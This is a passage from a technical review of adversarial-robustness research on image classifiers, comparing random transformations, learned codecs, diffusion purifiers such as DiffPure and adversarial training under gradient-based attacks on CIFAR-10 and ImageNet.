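On Imagenette, TRADES has 1.6 points lower clean accuracy than the random transformations but 27 points higher accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracies are almost equal, and adversarial training is 15 to 17 points more accurate under attack. Adversarially training the classifier behind the transformations helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the small gain to the training attack, which ran for 50 steps, while their attack needs more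 than a thousand before accuracy levels off.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still selected BaRT as one of the few defences to have withstood tailored attacks, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure appears to come from the re-evaluation, where it was well below the result for adversarial training.

### Attacks with and without averaging

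If randomness protects a classifier, an attack that ignores the randomness should fail. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) by removing EOT from attacks that had already succeeded. To compare attacks fairly, they counted gradient computations, which total k × m for an attack with k PGD steps and m random samples per step.

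The first defence tested rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack using ten steps with five samples per step and another using 50 steps with one sample per step both succeeded on every picture. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, both succeeded on 99.0% of pictures.

They then reran the published attacks on five older defences with one sample per step, adjusting the number of steps and the step size.

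| Defence | Steps × samples with EOT | Success (%) | Steps without EOT | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Statistical detection using noise | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

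In four of the five cases, the attack without EOT also needed fewer gradients in total. PGD uses a new random draw at every step, so taking many small steps averages over the randomness without EOT. Ordinary PGD defeated even random resizing, which has 12,528 patterns, in 200 steps.

The k-winners-take-all network in the table isn't random. The earlier attack sampled points around each image only to smooth the network's erratic gradient. The table's result for activation pruning probably applies only to the weakened 2018 re-implementation.

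EOT does help when there is enough randomness. Gao and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the picture and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, an attack using 100 steps and ten samples per step produced the attacker's chosen label on 40.3% of pictures. An attack using 1,000 single-sample steps, which requires the same number of gradients, succeeded on 34.8%. But with this much noise, the ImageNet classifier they used was only 57% accurate, even after training on noisy pictures.

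### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

A classifier that has never seen heavily transformed images will misclassify many of them, so developers train it on transformed images until its answer no longer depends on the transformation, a property called invariance. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the protection, because if the classifier gives the same answer with and without the transformation, attacking the defended system is no different from attacking the undefended classifier.

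They prove a version of this claim for a very simple problem. Each input is a single number x. Its label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best undefended classifier outputs the sign of x. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. The defence only adds a random number θ to x.
2. The classifier outputs the sign of x + θ − k and can adapt to the defence only by moving its threshold k.
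3. Once it has adapted, it takes a majority vote over a large number of draws of θ.
4. θ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker can change x by at most ε = 1.

Invariance is the probability that the defended classifier F_θ agrees with the undefended classifier F:

$$R(k) = \Pr[F_\theta(x) = F(x)]$$

The theorem states that as invariance rises, robustness strictly falls. Gao and colleagues define robustness here as the share of correctly classified inputs that the attacker cannot change. At threshold k it equals

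$$\frac{\Phi'(k-1)+\Phi'(1-k)}{\Phi'(k)+\Phi'(2-k)}$$

where Φ′ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The next table follows the classifier as it adapts. The first two columns of figures come from the appendix by Gao and colleagues, and the last is their product.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive (%) | All inputs correct under attack (%) |
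|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Random shift, not adapted (k = 0) | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Random shift, adapted (k = 1) | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Adapted, with majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

The random shift raises the survival rate from 59.4% to 70.4%, and adapting to it brings the rate back down. However, robust accuracy as usually defined, over all inputs, stays the same at every stage (last column). The defence only makes the classifier fail on clean inputs that the attacker would otherwise have had to change. This supports Gao and colleagues' view that the apparent robustness comes from errors the defence introduces. It also means their theorem depends on how they measure robustness. The theorem's setting is also far simpler than a neural network.

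Their experiments show a similar pattern on real pictures. With six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette, training the classifier on transformed pictures raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%. The next table shows the results for randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the attacker had to make the classifier output one particular label.

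| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before → after training on noise (%) | Attack success before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 → 83.6 | 52.1 → 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 → 77.9 | 1.1 → 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 → 71.1 | 0.0 → 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 → 56.7 | 0.0 → 12.3 |

Before the classifiers were trained on noise, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, so their resistance to attack was worthless. Afterwards the attack worked more often, as the trade-off predicts, but it still failed on most images at the three higher noise levels, which the simple model doesn't explain. Training on noise also changes the classifier, and Gao and colleagues noticed that its gradients became smoother. They accept that randomised smoothing remains useful for certifying robustness, and they expect random transformations to hinder attackers who can query the system only a few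 times.

### Learned codecs under exact gradients

A lossy codec encodes a picture in fewer bits, then decodes it into a picture that differs slightly from the original, mostly in details that people hardly notice. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such compression removes adversarial perturbations when the attacker can differentiate through the codec. They used several learned codecs and a differentiable approximation of JPEG on ImageNet.

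They trace the differences between codecs to what each one optimises. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R}$$

The rate term is the number of bits needed to encode a picture. Distortion, D, is the average difference between a picture and its reconstruction. Realism, R, is higher when the statistics of the reconstructions as a group are closer to those of natural pictures. A codec that turns a lawn into a smooth green area can have low distortion but poor realism. A more realistic codec generates plausible blades of grass that differ from those in the original.

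JPEG, Hyperprior and ELIC aim for low distortion. HiFiC adds a realism objective to a codec like Hyperprior. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind each codec after ten PGD steps at 4/255. In the last column, the attacker used BPDA with a U-net trained to imitate the codec.

| Codec | Realism | Clean | Attack on classifier alone | Exact gradient | U-net BPDA |
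|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.30 | 65.68 | 8.72 | 5.19 |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 0.98 |
| ELIC | Low | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 17.98 |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 28.96 |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80 | 51.04 | 26.68 | – |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 24.04 |
| CRDR | High | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 47.62 |
| MRIC | High | 63.06 | 59.28 | 39.00 | – |

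All the codecs except Hyperprior blocked most attacks computed on the classifier alone, much as the learned denoisers had. Hyperprior seemed immune to attacks using its exact gradient, but replacing that gradient with random noise made almost no difference, so the gradient was useless to the attack. Using the U-net imitation instead reduced accuracy to 0.98%. For CAP-GAN, the exact gradient had worked when BPDA with the identity function failed, so evaluators need to try both exact and approximate gradients.

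Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realistic codecs are harder to attack. These codecs' reconstructions contain fewer artefacts that the classifier never saw in training, and the invented details may cover the perturbation. Turning up the realism setting of CRDR and MRIC raised robust accuracy, but it also raised CRDR's clean accuracy by almost 16 points, which accounts for part of the gain. Realism also does not explain the differences between codec families, since HiFiC, a realistic codec, did worse than ELIC and the low-realism settings of CRDR and MRIC.

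Ten attack steps were too few to measure robustness reliably. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy with high-realism CRDR was 36.10% after ten steps, 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400. After 400 steps, accuracy was 7.68% with low-realism CRDR and 0.26% with JPEG. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell to 6.46% and was still dropping by about one percentage point each time the number of steps doubled.

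### Whether realism masks gradients

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the advantage of realistic codecs. At 16/255, 400 attack steps reduced high-realism CRDR to 1.30%, so its gradient does lead to adversarial examples when the budget is large. At 4/255, the exact gradient also worked better than the imitation. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism did not make the loss surface more irregular.

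These tests support the narrower conclusion that realism adds no masking beyond what the codec already causes. The standard deviation for the classifier alone was 0.05, about a sixth of either value, and Räber and colleagues acknowledge that both settings may mask gradients to some degree. When they attacked high-realism CRDR with gradients from other realism settings, its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 23.92% to 21.18%, so its own gradient was not the best one available for the attack. Success at a large budget also doesn't prove that the attack finds every adversarial example at a small one. The attacks in the main comparison all use gradients, and a gradient-free search such as Square Attack would have been a useful check.

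The results contradict the general claim that compression removes adversarial perturbations. With JPEG or Hyperprior, the classifier lost nearly all its accuracy once the attacker had a suitable gradient. Räber and colleagues also retested their earlier proposal to compress each image several times, and found that most of its robustness came from masked gradients. High-realism CRDR is a partial exception, since a fifth of the images were still classified correctly after a long attack at 4/255. Diffusion-based codecs might do better because their reconstructions are even more realistic, but Räber and colleagues left them out because of the computation required.

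Whether the CRDR codec outperforms adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps. Räber and colleagues report 35.88% accuracy for CRDR after ten steps, slightly ahead of 33.20% and 28.04% for two adversarially trained networks. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy is 19.22%, well below the 27.6% that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept under AutoAttack in 2020. The best ImageNet networks on RobustBench now reach almost 60%. Räber and colleagues also found that placing high-realism CRDR in front of 11 of the leaderboard's top models lowered the accuracy of every one.

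## Diffusion purification and its repeated re-evaluation

Diffusion models require so much computation that Räber and colleagues left diffusion-based codecs out of their tests. The same requirement has affected the testing of diffusion purifiers, the pre-processors that came closest to displacing adversarial training. The best known, DiffPure, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2022, ahead of every adversarially trained network in the comparison. Later attacks with better gradients reduced this to between 17% and 48% at the same budget of 8/255. The range is wide mainly because the teams used different rules for deciding when a randomised classifier has misclassified an image.

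### How DiffPure cleans a picture

The diffusion models that supply synthetic pictures for adversarial training start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, run only the end of that process. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked picture x_a up to a chosen time t*, on a scale where 0 means no noise and 1 means nothing but noise:

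$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. DiffPure then removes the noise by solving the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[\hat{x} + 2\,s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

β(t) sets how fast the noise changes, and dw̄ is a little fresh noise at every step. The network s_θ estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

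On CIFAR-10, t* is 0.1 and the purifier takes about 100 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The noise should mask the perturbation but leave enough of the image for the model to restore.

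Nie and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first proves that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as noise increases, which favours a large t*. The second bounds the distance between the purified picture and the clean original x:

$$\|\hat{x}(0)-x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

The bound holds with high probability. Here ε_a is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C_δ and C_s are constants. A small t* keeps the last two terms low, since too much noise destroys the picture's content. But the first term is the full size of the perturbation, whatever t* is, so the bound doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of it. Neither theorem covers a perturbation that an attacker has fitted to the purifier and classifier together, so that case had to be settled by experiment.

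Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure on 512 test images using AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples. With DiffPure in front of an ordinary WRN-28-10, accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under attack. The best adversarially trained network of that size reached 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, DiffPure reached 40.93% under attack, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training.

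DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks it had not been prepared for. Under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%.

### What the exact gradient costs

An end-to-end attacker has to backpropagate through about 100 runs of a large network, and storing the intermediate values takes memory proportional to the number of runs. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory. Researchers have used three workarounds.

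The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues chose, stores almost nothing. It starts from the purified picture and solves the reverse equation backwards, together with a second equation for the gradient a(t) of the loss with respect to the picture at time t:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f_{\mathrm{rev}}}{\partial \hat{x}}\right)^{\top} a$$

f_rev is the part of the reverse equation that multiplies dt. With infinitely small steps the result would be exact. A real solver takes finite steps, so the states it recovers on the way back differ from those the picture actually passed through, and the gradient inherits the error.

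Lee and Kim instead proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 rather than 100. Plain backpropagation through 10 steps fits in memory and gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier. The attacker uses this gradient to build the adversarial example, then tests it on the real purifier.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier:

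1. Run the whole purification and save the picture and the random noise at each step, but none of the network's internal values.
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified picture.
3. Load the state saved before the last step, run that one step again with its internal values, and backpropagate through it.
4. Discard those values and repeat for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

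Checkpointing keeps only one step's internal values in memory at any time. A saved CIFAR-10 picture takes about 12 kilobytes, so 100 of them need just over a megabyte. It requires a second forward run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing doubled the computing time on a related purifier, where plain backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. They also timed attacks on DiffPure with the three workarounds.

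| Method | Gradient | Memory for N purification steps | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | Exact | Grows with N | – |
| Adjoint method | Exact only with a perfect solver | Constant | 23 minutes |
| Surrogate process | Exact for a shorter purifier with n steps | Grows with n | 4 minutes |
| Checkpointing | Exact | Constant, apart from N small pictures | 18 minutes |

At 18 minutes per picture, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures would take about four months on the same hardware. All the evaluations below therefore use samples of at most a few hundred.

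### From 70.64% to about 47%

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD and 20 EOT samples per step, again on 512 images. Accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate gradient, so changing only the gradient lowered accuracy by more than 27 points.

Robust accuracy also depended on the attack. With the surrogate gradient, AutoAttack left it at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. Sitawarin and colleagues had already found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against random transformations. For diffusion purifiers, Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using the exact gradient if there is enough memory and the surrogate otherwise.

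They found similar errors in other defences. The stable neural ODE, whose apparent gain later disappeared on RobustBench, had also relied on the adjoint method. In their test, its robust accuracy was 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint gradient, above the 53.69% of the network without the ODE, but only 49.28% when the attack used plain backpropagation. The robust accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that predicts clean colour values from the surrounding area, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero under the exact gradient.

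Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, took another route to nearly the same figure for DiffPure. They suspected that the classifier's loss produces a weak gradient after so many steps, so they added a loss inside the purifier. If x_t is the picture at time t while noise is being added and x′_t is the picture at the same time on the way back, the attack maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

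where L_cls is the usual classification loss, d is a distance, and λ and w(t) are weights. The second term pushes the restored picture away from the path on which the noisy one came. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.88%. Against a purifier based on a discrete diffusion model, which has a fixed list of noise levels instead of a continuous equation, the attack left 54.69%, compared with 75.00% under BPDA. The scores of this attack are all multiples of 1/128, so the samples were probably no larger than 128 pictures.

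The paper also introduced a form of checkpointing that used almost constant memory for up to 1,000 steps. But both later teams report that the attack on DiffPure itself still used the adjoint method.

### Why the identity function is a poor substitute here

Before these attacks, researchers had mostly tested diffusion purifiers using BPDA with the identity function. That attack had broken PixelDefend, but it barely affects DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy under it, compared with 93.72% on clean images.

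The substitution assumes that a small change to the input comes out of the purifier unchanged. A simple model shows how wrong that can be. Suppose that natural pictures vary along some direction with variance s², following a normal distribution, and that the purifier adds noise and then makes the best single guess at the original. Of any change the attacker makes along that direction, the purifier passes on the fraction

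$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{\alpha s^2 + 1 - \alpha}$$

With DiffPure's α of 0.90, a direction with s = 1 keeps about 90% of the change, and one with s = 0.03 keeps less than 1%. Natural pictures vary a lot in their broad shapes and colours but little in pixel-level noise. An ordinary classifier's gradient consists largely of such noise, so an attacker who follows it uses the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes. The exact gradient multiplies each direction by the fraction that survives, which shifts the attack towards changes that the purifier keeps. The mismatch is the same kind as with the two-pixel blur, although DiffPure is nonlinear and takes many steps.

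Gradient-free attacks don't expose the weakness either. Kang, Song and Li measured 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 83.37% under SPSA, results that on their own would have supported the original claim.

### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

Several teams switched to checkpointing after 2023, and their results still disagreed. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, traced much of the disagreement to bugs. Checkpointing is exact only if the second run of each step repeats the first one, and small differences can ruin the gradient:

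- A widely used solver library stores the time in a different numerical format from the code that repeats the steps. The network therefore runs at slightly different times on the way back. On a test picture, this error alone made up over 90% of the gradient's size at t* = 0.03 and about 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1.
- DiffHammer, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, was meant to use a surrogate process. According to Kassis and colleagues, its code saved states from a run with small steps and then backpropagated as if the steps had been larger.
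- Some purifiers compare the picture with the original input at every step, to keep its content. This creates further paths from the input to the loss, and earlier attacks ignored them.
- Earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 EOT samples per step. The variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64.

With these problems fixed, Kassis and colleagues needed only ten attack steps, with 128 EOT samples per step, to bring DiffPure down to 48.05% on 256 images. Liu and colleagues had reported 62.11% with an earlier version of checkpointing.

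That is still no lower than Lee and Kim's result with the surrogate, which takes less compute, though their attack ran for 200 steps. In a direct comparison, with the label decided by majority vote, the attack left 43.75% of pictures correctly classified with the surrogate and 39.45% with the exact gradient, a difference of 11 pictures out of 256. Du and colleagues found a larger difference on 510 pictures, 50.59% against about 42%. The surrogate therefore seems to miss some adversarial examples, but far fewer than the adjoint method does.

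Correct gradients also removed most of the advantage of the specialised attacks. Under majority vote, DiffAttack's extra loss left DiffPure at 39.45%, the same as plain AutoAttack. DiffHammer, which tries to focus on the purification paths easiest to attack, left it at 38.28%, a difference of three images. Kassis and colleagues conclude that an attacker with accurate gradients needs no special loss, and support this with a theorem.

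### One draw, any draw or the majority

DiffPure adds different noise every time, so the same picture may get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next. Most early papers tested each finished adversarial example only once. Kassis and colleagues object that a single run is weak evidence of how often the defence would fail, and they report two other measures.

Worst-draw accuracy, which DiffHammer also uses, counts a picture as lost if any of N draws is wrong. It represents an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly, for example to a spam filter. Wang and colleagues set N to ten because a login system might block a user after that many attempts. Majority-vote accuracy counts a picture as lost only if more than half of the draws are wrong. It represents a different defence that purifies every picture N times and takes the most common label.

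The next table shows how far the measures diverge for a single picture with ten independent draws.

| Chance that one draw is wrong | One draw is right | All ten are right | No more than five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Majority voting protects images that are usually classified correctly after purification, but an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one draw to fail. Using AutoAttack with 100 steps on a WRN-70-16, Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 17.19% when counting the worst of ten draws and 39.45% by majority vote. With 128 draws, the majority-vote figure rose to 47.72%, although the attack also had better gradients.

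The drop from 89.06% clean accuracy to 17.19% worst-draw accuracy overstates the effect of the perturbation. Kassis and colleagues checked ten draws at every step of the attack and stopped at the first mistake, so an attack that ran to the end had about 1,000 chances to cause one. DiffPure also makes mistakes on clean pictures. Its clean accuracy in this test comes from a single draw, and the share of clean pictures that would survive ten draws must be lower. Some of the successful attacks behind the 17.19% may therefore have needed little perturbation. An attacker can exploit DiffPure's mistakes on clean pictures too, so they still count against the defence.

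Du and colleagues argue against early stopping because ending at the first wrong draw counts a lucky draw as a success for the attack. Their framework, MEFA, saves the adversarial image that the attack produces, purifies it 50 more times, and classifies it by the average class scores. When they ran DiffAttack and purified its images again, accuracy was 55.49% with one new draw and 61.57% with 50, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. For the discrete purifier, the figure rose from 54.69% to 67.65%.

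They also showed that accuracy measured with a single draw is noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one draw and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws.

MEFA's attack, which used 100 steps of APGD with 20 EOT samples and exact gradients, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.69% when measured on one draw and 42.75% when averaged over 50. For the discrete purifier, the figures were 40.20% and 35.29%. Averaging lowered accuracy under attack here but raised it in DiffBreak, probably because of the early stopping. In DiffBreak, voting discounts attacks that succeeded only on a lucky draw. In MEFA, the attack has already finished and made the wrong answer the most common one for most images, so averaging removes correct answers that came from lucky draws.

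### The figures side by side

The table collects the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All rows but the last refer to DiffPure.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack and gradient | Pictures | A picture survives if | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 512 | One draw is right | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps, surrogate | 512 | One draw is right | 46.84 |
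| Kang, Song and Li | WRN-28-10 | Extra loss, adjoint | Probably ≤ 128 | One draw is right | 46.88 |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, 10 steps, exact | 256 | One draw is right | 48.05 |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, 20 steps, exact | 256 | All 20 final draws are right | 30.86 |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, 100 steps, exact | 256 | All ten draws are right at every step | 17.19 |
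| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack, 100 steps, exact | 256 | The majority of ten is right | 39.45 |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | APGD, 100 steps, exact | 510 | The average of 50 is right | 42.75 |
| Du and colleagues, discrete purifier | WRN-28-10 | APGD, 100 steps, exact | 510 | The average of 50 is right | 35.29 |

The drop from 48.05% to 17.19% doesn't measure progress in attacks, because the classifier, the number of attack steps, the number of EOT samples and the rule for survival all changed between those two rows. Sampling error is also about six points either way for a sample of 256 images, and about four for one of 510. Under any survival rule that doesn't reward repeated attempts, the evidence is consistent with an accuracy of around 40% to 48%.

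An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so it scores the same under all three rules. The fairest comparison for DiffPure is with a WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2021 on synthetic images, because both defences use a generator trained on the same CIFAR-10 data. Lee and Kim list that network at 87.51% on clean images and 63.38% under AutoAttack, about 21 points above DiffPure's 42.75%. With the larger WRN-70-16, the adversarially trained version scores 66.10%, about 27 points above DiffPure's majority-vote score. The discrete purifier scores 28 points below the smaller network. The best adversarially trained networks have since reached about 75%.

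DiffPure has higher clean accuracy than the 2021 network, at 93.33% with 50 draws. It also classifies more pictures correctly overall if less than about a fifth of them are attacked. This takes 50 purifications per picture, each requiring about 100 network runs.

DiffPure compares better under the ℓ2 norm. At a budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured its accuracy at 77.65%, averaged over 50 draws. An adversarially trained WRN-28-10 in Lee and Kim's comparison had 78.80% under AutoAttack, but it was trained specifically on ℓ2 attacks, whereas DiffPure used the same diffusion model for both norms. With a single draw, DiffPure scored 70.00%, which means that averaging accounts for much of its strength here.

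DiffPure also no longer beats adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. With a ResNet-50, Du and colleagues measured 22% robust accuracy for DiffPure on 100 images, while Lee and Kim measured 39.11% for adversarial training under PGD. With a WRN-50-2, Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% for DiffPure by majority vote over eight draws and 12.11% by the worst of the eight. The adversarially trained WRN-50-2 in DiffPure's original comparison had 39.25%.

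Lee and Kim designed their own purifier, which runs eight rounds of purification, starting with little noise and ending with more. Its accuracy under attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, still below adversarial training, and 42.15% on ImageNet, three points above it. Both evaluations used surrogate gradients, and the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps. Attacks using the exact gradient later lowered DiffPure's accuracy by a further four to eight points, so the ImageNet lead may not hold.

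### Larger collapses

Other purifiers lost far more accuracy than DiffPure. GDMP adds guidance, a term that pulls each denoising step towards the input to preserve the picture's content. Because the input is the attacked picture, guidance can also bring back the perturbation. When Lee and Kim tested this with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared pixel error and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. BPDA gave 74% to 76% in all three cases, so it did not reveal the drop.

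MimicDiffusion (2024), by Song, Lai and colleagues, generates the image entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance. They reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack with a WRN-28-10. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to backpropagate through it to the input, and standard software discards the information needed to compute them by default. The original attack therefore had no useful gradient. Once Kassis and colleagues restored it, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote over 128 draws and 2.73% when a single misclassified draw counted as a failure. Even the majority-vote figure is lower than DiffPure's.

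The third case is a purifier by Hill and colleagues that uses an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low energy to natural-looking pictures. It moves the picture downhill for 1,500 steps, adding a little noise z each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)}) + \eta z_k$$

Hill and colleagues reported 54.90% under BPDA in 2021. Du and colleagues report 6.08% with exact gradients, but on a network they had retrained. The reason lies in the Jacobian of one step, which is

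$$I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x^{(k)})$$

The original network uses leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight lines, so its second derivative ∇²U is zero almost everywhere. The purifier's Jacobian is then the identity matrix, so identity BPDA gives the exact gradient, and an attacker gains nothing by computing it directly.

Du and colleagues replaced the activations with smooth ones and retrained the model. The smooth model's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact gradient, and this difference is the fair measure of what the exact gradient adds. The original model still scored about 53.5% when retested, but this is hardly evidence of robustness, since its gradient carries no information about how the purifier responds to input changes. A natural test would be to attack the original model with the smooth model's gradients, as BPDA allows.

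### A low-frequency attack outside the usual budget

With majority voting, diffusion purifiers kept some robustness to small pixel changes. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the added noise, which easily masks changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next. They therefore designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, adapting a method two of them had developed to remove watermarks from images.

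The attack passes the picture through a chain of blurring filters. An ordinary blur applies the same weights everywhere, but here each pixel has its own, and the attacker optimises all of them together with a direct change δ:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\;\ell\big(B_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,B_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-0.05,\;0\big\}$$

B_θ is the chain of filters, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the purified picture moves towards a wrong label. LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people. The second term penalises the attack only when that estimate exceeds 0.05, and there is no limit on how much a single pixel can change.

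Under majority voting on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13%, depending on the classifier, and GDMP's to 0.00% and 0.39%. On ImageNet, no purifier kept more than 0.39% accuracy. DiffPure had originally kept 55.0% accuracy against StAdv. With correct gradients, StAdv also defeated every system, though it visibly damaged the ImageNet images.

These scores aren't directly comparable to results at 8/255, because the attacker has a different and possibly much larger budget. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work instead of testing it on people, and they published example images for readers to judge.

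The same attack also reduced an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 to 0.78% accuracy, or two images out of 256. The paper labels this test with DiffPure's name, so the network may have received purified images, in which case the two defences failed even when combined. Kassis and colleagues suggest training on low-frequency changes as a possible remedy, but doubt it would be practical because an attacker can vary the number and size of the filters almost without limit.

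## Pre-processors combined with adversarial training

HGD, APE-GAN, CAP-GAN and DiffPure were not trained on end-to-end attacks, so their low scores may be due to their training rather than a weakness of pre-processing itself. Later experiments help separate these explanations by either putting a pre-processor in front of an adversarially trained classifier or training the pre-processor against end-to-end attacks.

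### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* that putting a denoiser in front of an already robust classifier can make it much less robust, which they called the robustness degradation effect. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers. The denoisers were APE-GAN, HGD and NRP, whose training attacks need no class labels. For APE-GAN and HGD, the training examples came from 40-step PGD on a TRADES classifier alone. The test attacks had full access to both the denoiser and the classifier.

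The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the TRADES classifier, and the others are for a PGD-trained one. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the picture instead of how much each pixel changes. JATP is the joint training method Zhou and colleagues proposed as a remedy.

| In front of the classifier | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | PGD with DLR loss | Wasserstein attack | AutoAttack, TRADES classifier |
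|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.38 | 43.29 | 43.27 | 24.39 | 44.10 |
| APE-GAN | 82.54 | 27.35 | 30.68 | 14.17 | 16.35 |
| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 | 10.23 | 6.97 | 17.36 |
| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 | 17.72 | 5.01 | 18.51 |
| JATP | 83.65 | 41.65 | 42.75 | 22.07 | 43.25 |

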